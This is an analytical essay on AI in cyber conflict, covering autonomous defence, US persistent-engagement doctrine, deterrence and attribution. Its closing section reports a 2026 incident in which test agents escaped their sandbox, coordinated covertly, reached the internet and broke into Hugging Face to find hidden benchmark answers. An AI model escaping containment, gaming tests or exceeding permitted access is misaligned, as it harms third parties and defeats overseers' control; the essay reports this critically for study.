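The 19 hours before the response began are harder to explain. The attacker's speed does not account for the delay between the alarm and the response, although O'Brien, the Symantec analyst, concluded that people cannot compete with attackers at machine speed, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The volunteers may have been at work or asleep, or may not have read the alarm. They may also have wanted to understand the attack before they shut anything down, or been unsure who could give the order. These are guesses, and they call for different remedies. An institute with nobody on duty needs a night shift or automatic isolation,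 while one where nobody knows who is in charge can solve the problem by designating someone in writing.

A simple rule could have removed most of this delay. A helpdesk server never needs to guess passwords on other machines, so software could disconnect any helpdesk server that starts doing so. The automatic isolation tool on the hospital's list of possible purchases does this. If such a tool had acted as soon as the institute detected the attack, the agent would have had about 20 minutes instead of 28 hours, though it might still have copied some data. A false alarm would have left the institute without its helpdesk for a night, which is much easier to accept than an emergency department losing its scans.

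Containing the attack took the last nine hours and required more judgement. The team had to find out which services the agent had reached, and each discovery could lead to another place to look, so no list written in advance could cover everything. An AI investigator that read the records, followed each lead and proposed what to disconnect might have reduced the nine hours to one. Of the delays in this attack, this one gives the best reason to use an AI that can choose its own next step.

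### The arguments for autonomous defenders

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, explain why such attacks may become common. The authors, who work at universities and an Australian research agency, start from the economics of crime. An attack is worth attempting when:

p × V > c

Here p is the chance of success, V is the average amount a success brings in, and c is the cost of an attempt. When each tailored attack took an expert weeks of work, c was high and attackers saved such attacks for valuable targets. In a Dutch government laboratory test, the AI tool ARTEX took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2, according to *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (YAC News, 2026). At that price, an attacker who succeeds once in 1,000 attempts breaks even if each success brings in €2,000. If each attempt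 required €5,000 of expert work, the same attacker would need each success to bring in €5 million. Small organizations could therefore face attacks that used to be too expensive to use on them.

Once inside, an attacking agent can study the network, change its methods when blocked and imitate a legitimate user. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defences built to recognize known attacks will miss much of this. They also don't expect the safeguards that AI companies build into their models to help much, because attackers can download open-weight models and remove the safeguards. They want defenders to build their own attacking agents, confine them to closed and audited practice networks, and use the findings to train agents that can only defend.

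This is close to the contests between red and blue teams that Drexler proposed, and most of the work happens before any real attack. It is a good argument for using AI to prepare for AI attackers, but it less directly supports letting a defending agent choose its own goals on a live network.

In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier warn that attackers might search for new flaws during an intrusion instead of months beforehand. Their examples include Russian malware that used a language model to generate its commands as it ran. If intruders can devise their next step during an attack, defenders who rely on a fixed list of warning signs will fall behind.

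Yet the defences that Adkins, Evron and Schneier foresee are mostly faster ways of finding and fixing flaws. The most ambitious is a "self-healing network", in which organizations find flaws in the software they run and patch it without waiting for the vendor. This might need AI that works all the time, but the AI would repair software rather than pursue intruders. The three authors call their forecasts speculation. Adkins was a security executive at Google and Evron ran an AI security company, so both had commercial ties to the field.

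Aubley (2026) calls for autonomous response more directly in *Autonomous AI Defense*, arguing for taking AI "off the leash" so that it can detect and remove threats at machine speed. Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, reports a warning from Palo Alto Networks that security teams will need structural changes to handle their workload. The company sells security software and incident response services, so it benefits if customers believe this. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no such commercial interest, has also seen a clear rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Lahousse.

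Symantec sells security products too, but most of O'Brien's immediate advice concerns rules that people set in advance. He recommends using software to block suspicious behaviour and inspect data before it leaves a device, and tying every action by an AI agent to a named person. Lahousse concludes that AI has made attackers faster and cheaper but not smarter, and that they still get in mainly through passwords, management systems and known flaws. If so, ordinary prevention would stop many of the attacks that people cite as reasons for autonomous defence.

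### Fast action and open-ended goals

The Dutch attack is strong evidence that some defensive actions should not wait for a person. An intruder who takes control of a server within seconds can do a lot of harm before anyone reads an alarm, and a small organization cannot afford to keep experts on duty all night. But a program can disconnect a server in a second by following a rule, without pursuing any further goal.

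People can also give their approval before the attack. Tim Burke, whose company manages computer systems for other businesses, told Infosecurity Magazine that organizations should know in advance who has the authority to isolate systems and restrict accounts. The hospital could decide that software may disconnect the file-transfer server at any hour without further permission, but must call a doctor before it changes anything in the emergency department.

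Investigation needs more freedom because nobody can list every lead in advance, but it still has a natural beginning and end. An alarm could start an AI investigator with a time limit of a few hours, permission to read the records and a short list of machines it may disconnect. The investigator would set its own sub-goals, such as finding where a stolen password had worked, and hand over to a person when the intruder was contained or time ran out. If another alarm followed, the hospital could start a new investigation using the notes from the first.

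The case for a standing defender would be stronger if an intruder repeatedly did something that no approved action covered, and did serious harm before a person could extend the permissions. None of these attacks clearly happened that way, though future ones could as attackers improve. Tests of defending agents against live opponents would be better evidence of whether a standing defender is needed than the speed of the attackers alone.

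The mistakes made by attackers' agents are a reason for caution. One agent made its operator's files public, and another spoiled its own attack. Such mistakes do little harm to a criminal, but a defending agent with permission to disconnect machines and cancel passwords could make them in a hospital.

Even a perfect response leaves the attackers free to come back. If the hospital disconnects its server within a second and removes every trace of the intrusion by morning, the attackers have lost one night's access and perhaps €2 in computing costs. They still have their tools, their own machines and a list of other hospitals.

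## The case for continuous operations against attackers outside one's own network

A hospital has no legal right to interfere with its attackers' machines and seldom knows where they are, but a government may have both the authority and the skill to act against them. Since 2018, the United States military has operated continuously against foreign hackers instead of saving its cyber forces for a war. This doctrine is called "persistent engagement", and disrupting adversaries at their source, outside American networks, is called "defend forward".

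The arguments for continuous operations are about how often a state should act, and people made them before AI could do much of the work. They don't show that such operations need a standing AI agent, even though a campaign that never ends sounds like a natural job for one.

### Constant contact and the initiative

*Cyber Persistence Theory*, a 2022 book by Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett, gives the fullest account of the theory. Goldman and Harknett had both worked at US Cyber Command, the military organization responsible for these operations, so they were partly explaining a doctrine they had helped to shape.

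The theory starts from the fact that computer networks connect every state to every other, and to companies and criminals. States are therefore in constant contact online, whereas their armies may meet only at a border or in a war. The technology also keeps changing, and anyone can access it. NSI (2023), a research company, adds in slides on the theory that the technology is "inherently vulnerable" to uses its owners did not expect.

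In cyberspace, a state can take what it wants without threatening anyone. In an interview on the podcast Unsolicited Response (2023), Fischerkeller described cyberspace as a third strategic environment, different from both conventional and nuclear conflict. States with nuclear weapons try to influence each other through threats they hope never to carry out, whereas a state that wants the designs of a rival's aircraft can copy them. The theft is over by the time the rival notices, and it is too small to start a war about, but hundreds of such thefts can add up to a real shift in power.

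This is why the three authors think deterrence can neither explain nor manage most of what states do to each other online. Restraint also fails, because the other side carries on. According to NSI, defence helps only in the moment and has little effect on the adversary's overall capacity to act. In *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021) called better defence of American networks essential but not sufficient.

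States therefore have to seize the initiative and keep it. Harknett told the security company Tanium that security depends on anticipating how adversaries will exploit vulnerabilities and on exploiting adversaries' own vulnerabilities. Fixing one's own software in time fits the first half of this definition, so the theory is compatible with preventive hardening.

The theory assumes that software will always be full of flaws, but Google's experience with Rust suggests that engineers can remove most of one important class of them. If they did so everywhere, defence would have more than a momentary effect, because attackers would lose exploits that had taken them months to develop. But replacing the world's old code will take many years, and doing so will not stop attackers from stealing passwords. The theory's description of cyberspace will therefore probably stay roughly right for some time.

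### United States policy from 2018 to 2026

Cyber Command adopted the idea in a 2018 vision statement. It planned to contest adversaries continuously, wherever they operated, so that they would have to shift resources from attacking to protecting themselves. The Defense Department's cyber strategy of the same year introduced the phrase "defend forward" and applied it even to hostile activity well short of armed conflict.

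General Paul Nakasone, who then led Cyber Command, argued in 2019 that its forces could not "operate episodically". He wrote that a constantly active force is much more likely to disrupt a plot than one limited to occasional reconnaissance. The Defense Department's 2023 strategy kept the practice. It also reported from experience that cyber capabilities do little to deter anyone if a state holds them in reserve or uses them on their own.

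The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released in March, promises to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems". RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, a collection of reactions from a British defence institute, calls this emphasis on striking first a major departure. *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, says it is consistent with "defend forward", the policy of disrupting attackers at their source. Skadden is closer to the truth, since that policy was already eight years old. The larger change is that the White House also wants private companies to help disrupt adversaries' networks.

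In August 2026, a US presidential memorandum set up a programme for private companies to run cyber operations against attackers outside their own networks. Mondaq's *Navigating The New Presidential Memorandum On Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) explains that companies may act only against foreign criminal organizations, with the government's approval and under its supervision. They may not target hackers directed by a state, according to Stanciuc's *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (2026).

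The military was also due to replace its 2023 strategy, and The Record reported that officials hoped to finish the new one in the summer. On 2 September, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials had previewed a plan emphasizing offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry.

### What the operations do

The least controversial operations take place by invitation. In a "hunt forward" operation, US Cyber Command sends a team to a partner country to search its networks for foreign intruders. The host gets help removing them, and the Americans learn about tools that the same intruders may use against the United States. One team worked in Ukraine from December 2021 to March 2022, around the start of Russia's full-scale invasion.

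Since November 2018, Cyber Command has also posted some of the malicious software it finds to VirusTotal, a public database that security companies use to update their products. A hospital with no ties to Cyber Command can then benefit through its ordinary antivirus software. The attackers have to change their tools or risk discovery.

Disrupting adversaries' own systems is more aggressive. The first well-known target was the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that used fake social media accounts to influence American voters. On the day of the midterm elections in November 2018, Cyber Command cut off the company's internet access. American officials told the *Washington Post* that the disruption lasted through election day and for about a day afterwards. It did not put the company out of business. In 2020, Facebook removed fake accounts that it linked to people who had worked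 there.

In the autumn of 2020, Cyber Command acted against TrickBot, a criminal network that had infected over a million computers since 2016 and often opened the way for ransomware. The operation temporarily cut the criminals off from many of the infected machines. Microsoft acted against TrickBot separately, through the courts. It initially identified 69 of the network's main servers and disabled 62. The criminals tried to add 59 new ones within days, and Microsoft disabled all but one of those.

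Even this did not protect hospitals for long. On 28 October, American agencies warned them of an imminent wave of ransomware attacks and named TrickBot as one of the tools involved. TrickBot was active again in 2021, and its operators shut it down only in February 2022, after many of them had moved on to newer malware.

Supporters of persistent engagement can reply that a single operation was never supposed to be enough. If a gang takes R days to rebuild after each disruption, and the government disrupts it every T days, where T is at least R, the gang is out of action for this share of the time:

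R ÷ T

Suppose a gang takes ten days to rebuild after the government disrupts it. A disruption every 100 days keeps the gang offline 10% of the time, and one every 20 days keeps it offline half the time, which is a good argument for acting often. But if AI helped the gang rebuild in one day, a disruption every 20 days would keep it offline only 5% of the time. The government would have to act every other day to keep it offline half the time.

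Lori Reynolds, a former head of the Marine Corps' cyber forces, has a similar concern. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, she thinks AI will probably strain persistent engagement, because the military designed that strategy for a few sophisticated adversaries. She called the strategy "insufficient by itself". A campaign that repeatedly disrupts five Russian or Chinese groups may have little effect on 500 criminals who each rent a server for a few euros.

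### Whether the campaign makes conflict worse

Healey responded to Cyber Command's vision in *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace*, soon after the vision appeared in 2018. He, a former Air Force intelligence officer who had also worked at the White House, thought the command had diagnosed the situation correctly and that its new way of operating was appropriate, but he worried about where it would lead.

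In later work, he described the problem in terms of feedback. Each American operation could make adversaries more cautious, which should gradually calm the conflict (negative feedback), or give them another reason to attack, which would escalate it (positive feedback). The conflict can escalate even if neither side acts in bad faith. American officials see their operations as a response to years of intrusions, but Iran can say the same of its own, because the Stuxnet program had sabotaged its nuclear centrifuges by 2010.

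The doctrine's defenders reply that years of constant contact have stayed below armed conflict. They argue that rivals have reached an unspoken understanding about what is acceptable. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reviews arguments about cyber conflict and lists a similar one, that these conflicts escalate within cyberspace but have not yet escalated beyond it. He also cites Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis, who compared cyber operations to a pressure release valve.

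This record is good evidence that ordinary espionage and disruption rarely start wars. It is weaker evidence about a serious crisis, when a government that finds foreign hackers in its air-defence network may assume that bombers will follow. That assumption would have some basis, since Cyber Command has taken part in American military action against Iran and Venezuela, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). Healey and Jervis themselves thought operations that relieve pressure in normal times could be dangerous in a crisis.

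Allies also object that disrupting attackers at their source may mean entering allied networks, because attackers often route their operations through rented or stolen servers in friendly countries. Max Smeets, a political scientist who studies military cyber operations, has warned that doing this without consent could damage trust. It could also ruin an ally's intelligence operation if the ally was watching the same server. An adversary might even choose servers in a particular country to cause a dispute between allies. Smeets proposed that NATO allies agree in advance on when they may operate in each other's networks and whom they must tell. Hunt forward operations avoid most of the problem because the host country has asked for help.

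### Why success is hard to measure

General Joshua Rudd, who now leads Cyber Command, told Congress that the command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025. He did not elaborate, according to Nextgov. The command was clearly busy, but it could have carried out that many missions even if its doctrine was failing.

The number of attacks the missions prevented would be a more useful measure, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The 2018 midterm elections passed without interference on the scale of 2016. Cutting off the Internet Research Agency may have helped, or Russia may have cared less about a midterm than about a presidential election. A fall in detected attacks may mean that a group has given up or that it has switched to tools nobody recognizes yet. Attacks could also rise even if the missions prevented some.

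Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders know only about the few operations that officials chose to describe or leak. How long a group stays offline and how many new victims it has would be better measures than the number of missions. Both measures suggest a real but brief effect on TrickBot.

The campaign also takes up trained staff, some of whom could be protecting power stations and water systems at home. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, notes that Cyber Command has struggled to provide enough trained people for its existing missions, and doubts whether the command can support a war and speed up its disruption campaigns at the same time.

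### A permanent campaign can consist of separate tasks

A cyber campaign can go on for decades as a series of operations, each with a target, an approval and an end. Nakasone wrote that a persistent force should pursue objectives that national leaders set, and warned against "engagement for engagement's sake". His argument doesn't require any one person or program to operate continuously and choose its own targets.

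Many operations also take a long time to prepare. In September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered Cyber Command to counter foreign threats to the midterm elections, according to Executive Gov's *Hegseth Issues Memo to Counter Foreign Threats to Elections*. The order came about five weeks before the vote. Andrew Schoka, who worked at the command during the 2020 elections, thought this might be too late. In Mediafax's *Ordin fără precedent înaintea alegerilor din SUA*, a Romanian report based on CNN's coverage, he says that such work requires months of planning and coordination, and that much of its effect comes well before election day. An AI that could act in milliseconds would not remove most of that delay, although one that helped analysts study adversaries' networks might.

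Lohn's list contains the same distinction between tactics and strategy that Drexler drew. A single engagement in cyber conflict moves at network speed, but a campaign moves more slowly. Even the group that used Claude against about 30 organizations kept people in charge of the main decisions.

American officials have so far said they will keep people involved. In June 2026, President Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure their systems are steerable and controllable, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). Cyber Command is testing different degrees of human oversight, according to Axios, but has ruled out fully autonomous deployment. The FBI, which disrupts criminals' systems under court orders, plans to use AI agents subject to human review and legal controls, according to Mondaq's *Declassified* (2026).

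The Army has given the most specific account of its plans for AI agents. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) describes an effort that began in April with agents for a few roles, such as data engineering, and now aims to reproduce a whole team of network defenders. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said the agents could help run, defend or attack networks. As of 2026, a human is involved in all their work, but Eubank intends to give the agents more independence as they prove reliable. The Army's Project Griffin is meant to produce agents that detect and respond to threats autonomously on the Army's own networks.

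### Acting on machines that belong to someone else

The Army has good reason to begin with its own networks. Unlike with someone else's server, it knows what its own machines do and can usually reconnect one that an agent has disconnected by mistake.

Suppose a criminal group runs its attacks through an outdated server in a second hospital, without that hospital's knowledge. An AI agent traces the attacks to the server and disables it. This stops the attacks but also cuts off the second hospital's laboratory results. The agent could not tell what else the server was used for, and the hospital had no chance to object. Criminals who expected such a response could choose hospital servers on purpose. They could also plant false evidence to make an agent disable an uninvolved machine.

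The August memorandum has rules for some of these mistakes. Mondaq's *License To Hack?* (2026) explains that officials from two government departments must approve every package of operations in writing. A company must stop at once and notify the Justice Department if it accidentally targets an American person or American infrastructure, or goes beyond what the officials approved. An autonomous agent could follow this rule only if it recognized its own mistake, and it might not. The memorandum also leaves companies open to civil claims for the damage they cause, and the criminals may retaliate against them.

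The ban on acting against state-directed hackers is also hard to automate. Lohn notes that some criminal groups are influenced by the state that protects them, and that some members are government hackers earning extra money. An agent that misjudged a group could turn a police matter into an international incident. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*, an opinion article, warns that attribution is still so unreliable that it puts the companies' own infrastructure and data at significant risk. It adds that China revised its law on mobilizing civilians for national defence 16 days after the memorandum. The revision came too soon to be mainly a response, but if both countries use private hackers, each will find it harder to tell whether the other's government ordered an attack.

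In *AI-Cyber Operations*, Bearman (2026) still wants the United States to lead in this field, and argues that government and industry must create suitable safeguards. Written approval for each operation is one such safeguard, but there will be pressure to relax it if attackers learn to rebuild in hours while approvals take weeks. Officials could then approve a narrow type of action in advance, as the hospital could for its own server. For example, they might give software permission for 30 days to disable any server that runs one gang's control program and belongs to a hosting company that has agreed to this.

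The answers to the four questions therefore depend on whether the questions are about the campaign or about an AI system used in it, such as one that helps with a hunt forward operation.

| | The campaign | An AI system on one hunt |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it run? | Indefinitely | Until the team leaves the host's network |
| Who sets its targets? | National leaders and military commanders | The team, within the networks that the host has opened |
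| What may it do without approval? | Only what leaders have already authorized | Search records and report what it finds |
| May it set its own sub-goals? | Commanders may plan new operations toward the leaders' objectives | Yes, within the search, such as tracing a stolen password |

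## Whether deterrence and attribution can restrain AI-enabled attackers

Disrupting a gang's servers stops it from attacking for a few days or weeks. Deterrence aims to persuade the gang not to attack at all, because it expects to fail or to suffer for it. Supporters of persistent engagement think this rarely works online, and Harknett and Nye (2017) debated the point in *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?*

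Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, thought deterrence could work about as well online as it does against ordinary crime, which is imperfectly. AI makes attacks cheaper and changes the evidence they leave, so both parts of his argument need checking. AI has also produced a new kind of attack, which no person decides to carry out. AI agents broke into a company this way in July 2026.

### When an attack is worth attempting

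Zhuo and colleagues' condition for a worthwhile attack compares the likely gain with the cost. Punishment adds one more term:

expected profit = p × V − c − q × F

Here p is the chance of success, V is the gain from a success and c is the cost of an attempt, as before. The chance that someone holds the attacker responsible is q, and F is the penalty in dollars.

Suppose a criminal group would gain $100,000 from a successful attack on the hospital. It succeeds 5% of the time and spends $2,000 on each attempt. If it doesn't fear punishment, it makes an average of $5,000 − $2,000 = $3,000 per attempt. The hospital then installs patches promptly and divides its network, which cuts the chance of success to 1%. Now the group would lose an average of $1,000 per attempt, and if it knows this, it will leave the hospital alone, an effect called deterrence by denial.

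AI then reduces the cost of an attempt to $50, and the same attack on the same hardened hospital makes $950.

| | Chance of success | Cost of an attempt | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 5% | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| After hardening | 1% | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| After hardening, attacker uses AI | 1% | $50 | $950 |
| No hardening, attacker uses AI | 5% | $50 | $4,950 |

To deter this group by denial alone, the hospital would have to reduce the chance of success below one in 2,000, which is 20 times lower than the level it has already reached. It could also reduce the gain by keeping backups good enough that it never needs to pay a ransom. A successful attack might then earn the group only $5,000 from selling stolen records, and the group would just break even. If the hospital does neither, the expected penalty, q × F, has to exceed $950. If the police catch the group once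 in every 1,000 attempts, the penalty must be worse for the group than losing $950,000.

The calculation treats every attacker as a business, but a spy wants information and a dismissed employee may want revenge. It also assumes that attackers know the odds, when they can act only on what they believe the odds to be. Nye notes that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may see the same risk very differently.

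The calculation also covers only one target at a time. A group that can make only ten attempts a month will choose hospitals that have not hardened their systems, so a hospital has benefited from being slightly harder to attack than its neighbours. If AI lets the group try every target, it can attack the hardened hospitals too.

A penalty also does not grow with the number of attacks in the way the formula implies. A group that makes 1,000 attempts, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being caught, has a 63% chance of being caught at least once. But its members go to prison only once, and by then they expect to have made $950,000. The penalty would have to be equivalent to a loss of about $1.5 million to offset that gain. Deterring large-scale attackers therefore requires heavier penalties, unless the courts add up the sentences.

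### Nye's four means

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (winter 2016–17), Nye objected to treating all deterrence like nuclear deterrence. The United States wants to prevent every nuclear attack, but it only expects to reduce crime. He listed four ways to discourage cyberattacks: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms.

A government can punish a cyberattack offline by expelling diplomats, imposing sanctions or, in an extreme case, using military force. Denial includes the ability to recover quickly, since an attack that causes only an hour's inconvenience is hardly worth the effort. Denial also works on attackers whom nobody has identified.

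Entanglement means that the attacker depends on the victim and would share the damage. In 2009, the Chinese army urged its government to sell some of China's large dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. Nye thought similar reasoning might stop China from attacking the American power grid. But North Korea has few economic ties to lose. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* restates Nye's argument and says entanglement is likely to influence China more than some other states.

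Norms work through reputation. Most countries regard chemical weapons as unacceptable, so a government that uses them damages its standing with other countries even if no one retaliates. A ban on malicious programs would be hard to enforce because the same code can have legitimate uses, and a state could recreate a destroyed stockpile within minutes. Nye preferred norms that protect certain targets, such as power and water systems in peacetime. A United Nations group of experts took this approach in 2015.

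Entanglement and norms do little to deter the criminals who attack hospitals directly, because these criminals have no trade to lose and no reputation among governments. Both could still influence the government of the country where the criminals live, if it wants good relations with the victims' governments. Against the criminals themselves, a hospital can rely only on denial and whatever punishment the police can arrange. *Beyond Denial*, a 2025 report by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that defence and resilience are not enough to deter attackers, and that a credible threat of legal and political consequences is also needed.

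### How investigators establish who did it

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, which depends on skill, time and money as well as evidence. They divide the work into three levels:

- On the technical level, investigators use computer records and leftover code to work out how the intruders got in and what they did.
- On the operational level, analysts combine this with other information, such as who would want the stolen data and who had the necessary skills, and they test competing explanations.
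- On the strategic level, senior officials judge who was responsible and why, and decide how to respond.

Attribution usually becomes less certain from one level to the next. Records can prove that an intruder used a particular flaw, but they rarely show why the intruder attacked.

In 2014, for example, the security company CrowdStrike linked a series of coordinated break-ins to a Chinese army unit by combining clues that would not have been convincing individually. One of its researchers noticed the nickname "cpyy" in the break-ins. Registration records connected the nickname to a man called Chen Ping, whose online photo albums included pictures of military hats and an office. The researcher matched the buildings in the photographs to the unit's Shanghai headquarters.

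Governments can draw on much more evidence. After foreign spies broke into American military and research networks in the late 1990s, investigators combined the computer evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings. They attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. The hospital has none of these resources and would struggle to persuade anyone to use them on its behalf, because investigators give most attention to the most damaging attacks.

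Jon Lindsay argued in his 2015 article *Tipping the Scales* that attribution is easiest where the stakes are highest. Nye quotes his conclusion that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else". An attack that shuts down a country's power grid takes a skilled team months to prepare, which leaves evidence, and the victim would spend almost anything to find the culprits. A criminal who steals from one hospital leaves less evidence and faces a much smaller investigation. If Lindsay is right, the threat of punishment may help explain why catastrophic attacks have been rare, but it offers the hospital little protection.

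Egloff observes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that governments and companies have attributed much of the significant activity online, contrary to what many people believe. The security scholar Herbert Lin adds that attackers cannot be sure of staying hidden. Some deterrence is therefore possible even when attribution is imperfect.

Blaming the wrong attacker is still a real danger. When hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia. The US Justice Department later identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Even identifying the right attacker may not settle what a government should do. Sakellariadis argues in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* that officials also need to establish how culpable the attacker was, which takes more time and evidence and makes them reluctant to rely on punishment.

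A mathematical study from 2019, *Deterrence in Cyberspace*, finds that better attribution technology will not always improve deterrence. A government that has come to expect clear evidence might hesitate to act on anything less, which would help attackers who are good at keeping the evidence unclear. This does not imply that governments should stop investing in the technology. The study recommends retaliating firmly when the culprit is obvious and holding back otherwise. It also treats deterrence as a global problem, because when one country attacks often, others can hope that it will be blamed for their attacks.

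### How AI changes the evidence

Some traditional clues to who carried out an attack are losing their value. The security company Kaspersky suspected that Spanish speakers wrote a spying program called Careto, partly because it contained slang that a non-native speaker would be unlikely to know. American prosecutors found that five Chinese officers had switched off part of their equipment at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan warned that attackers could easily fake language and working hours. With AI, faking either takes almost no effort. A language model can write natural Spanish slang, imitate the style of another group's code and operate at any hour.

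Skill is also becoming a weaker clue to who carried out an attack. Investigators concluded that only a few governments could have built Stuxnet, because it used four or five zero-days and required detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges. Knowledge of the centrifuges would still narrow the list of suspects today, but the use of zero-days would narrow it much less. The AI agent that broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure used two zero-days to reach a helpdesk. More people can now carry out attacks that once suggested a state was responsible, and investigators have more attacks to look into.

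AI can also make attribution easier, because many attackers now rent their most important tool from a company that keeps records. When GTG-1002 used Claude against about 30 organizations, Anthropic could see what the group had asked for. A provider's logs may show the account, the payment, the times of use and the attacker's instructions in plain language. Those instructions can be evidence of motive, which leftover code seldom provides. Attackers can lie to the model about their purpose, as GTG-1002 did, but they still have to reveal something about what they want it to do.

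A provider can also close an account without knowing who owns it. Nye noticed an earlier way to punish an anonymous attacker, which is for the victim to publish the attacker's code. Software companies can then fix the flaws it uses, and the attacker loses an expensive tool. Closing an account is probably a much smaller penalty. If a group loses an account after every ten attempts, and replacing it costs $500 in fees and lost work, each attempt costs $50 more, and the attack on the hardened hospital still makes $900.

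Attackers can avoid AI providers' logs and bans by running an open-weight model on their own machines. Providers in some countries may also refuse to share their records with foreign investigators. AI will therefore probably make it easier to identify attackers who use the leading commercial models carelessly, but harder to identify all others. The number of attackers who are harder to identify is likely to grow as open-weight models improve.

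Investigators can also use AI without keeping an agent running continuously. An AI could compare new malware with thousands of older samples or argue against the leading explanation, then give its findings to an analyst. A prompt response makes a threat of punishment more credible, but a week's delay would not undermine an indictment the way it would an attempt to stop an intruder. Automatic retaliation would be reckless while attackers can plant false evidence so easily.

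### What indictments and sanctions have achieved

The most encouraging case began in May 2014, when the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing trade secrets. China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues, so the indictment at first seemed to have backfired. In the summer of 2015, American officials signalled that sanctions might follow. That September, President Xi Jinping promised that China would not steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, a kind of spying it had previously refused to distinguish from others.

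Nye thought that the threat of sanctions and the embarrassment of the indictment had changed what China said, and perhaps what it did. He also cited a 2016 press report that Chinese hacking of American companies had declined. The improvement did not last. In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers with stealing from companies around the world, and officials accused China of breaking its promise.

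The effect of a warning to Russia was even less certain. President Obama reportedly warned President Putin in September 2016 against interfering in the American election, and the White House sent another message over a crisis hotline eight days before the vote. Russian activity seemed to slow. The administration called this a success, but critics said Russia had already achieved its main goals.

Criminals offer a better test of whether personal penalties work, because they have no government duties to carry out. In May 2024, the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian they identified as the leader of the ransomware group LockBit, and American prosecutors indicted him. Police had seized many of the group's servers three months earlier, so it is hard to tell how much the sanctions added. LockBit was badly weakened but released a new version of its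 software in 2025.

Khoroshev is unlikely to stand trial as long as he stays in Russia. The sanctions may have mattered more because they made it illegal for Americans to pay him. That reduces the gain, V in the formula, even if the police never catch anyone.

RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* describes how Western governments have continued to rely on sanctions and public accusations. OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work, Will Anything?* (2024) considers sanctions of limited value as a deterrent, which fits these cases better than saying that sanctions work or that they are useless. Nye's *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?* (2022) calls it simplistic to say that deterrence fails online. That is a fair objection, because nobody can count the attacks that people decided not to launch. But none of these cases shows a penalty permanently stopping a determined group, and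 all of them began before attackers had AI that could carry out most of an attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

All these penalties assume that a person chose to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents while testing how well its models could exploit software, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

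The test gave each agent a program to break into and a hidden answer to retrieve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave messages for each other and to get online. Some then looked for the answers on other companies' systems. Of the tasks they discussed on their message board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

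The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and copied a limited amount of private data. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI company, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on the company's own network, and on 20 July its investigators connected the two. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that they made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and learned that they were already cancelled. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement the next day.

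Attribution normally starts with evidence from the victim's machines. In this case, the attacker's own records, which included the agents' written reasoning, showed who was responsible within days. If a criminal had run the same agents on rented servers, Hugging Face might still not know who attacked it.

Knowing whose agents carried out the attack did not settle who was to blame. OpenAI describes the attack as "dangerous actions that no human directed". An employee of Hugging Face who helped investigate it told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a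 related security incident in early July did not understand how serious this was. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report says the company considers the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security.

OpenAI published a long technical account and commissioned an outside review, which is more than many companies would do. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers, the research firms METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The review therefore didn't cover what OpenAI knew in May and June, which matters most for deciding how far the company was to blame.

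### Why threats may not restrain software

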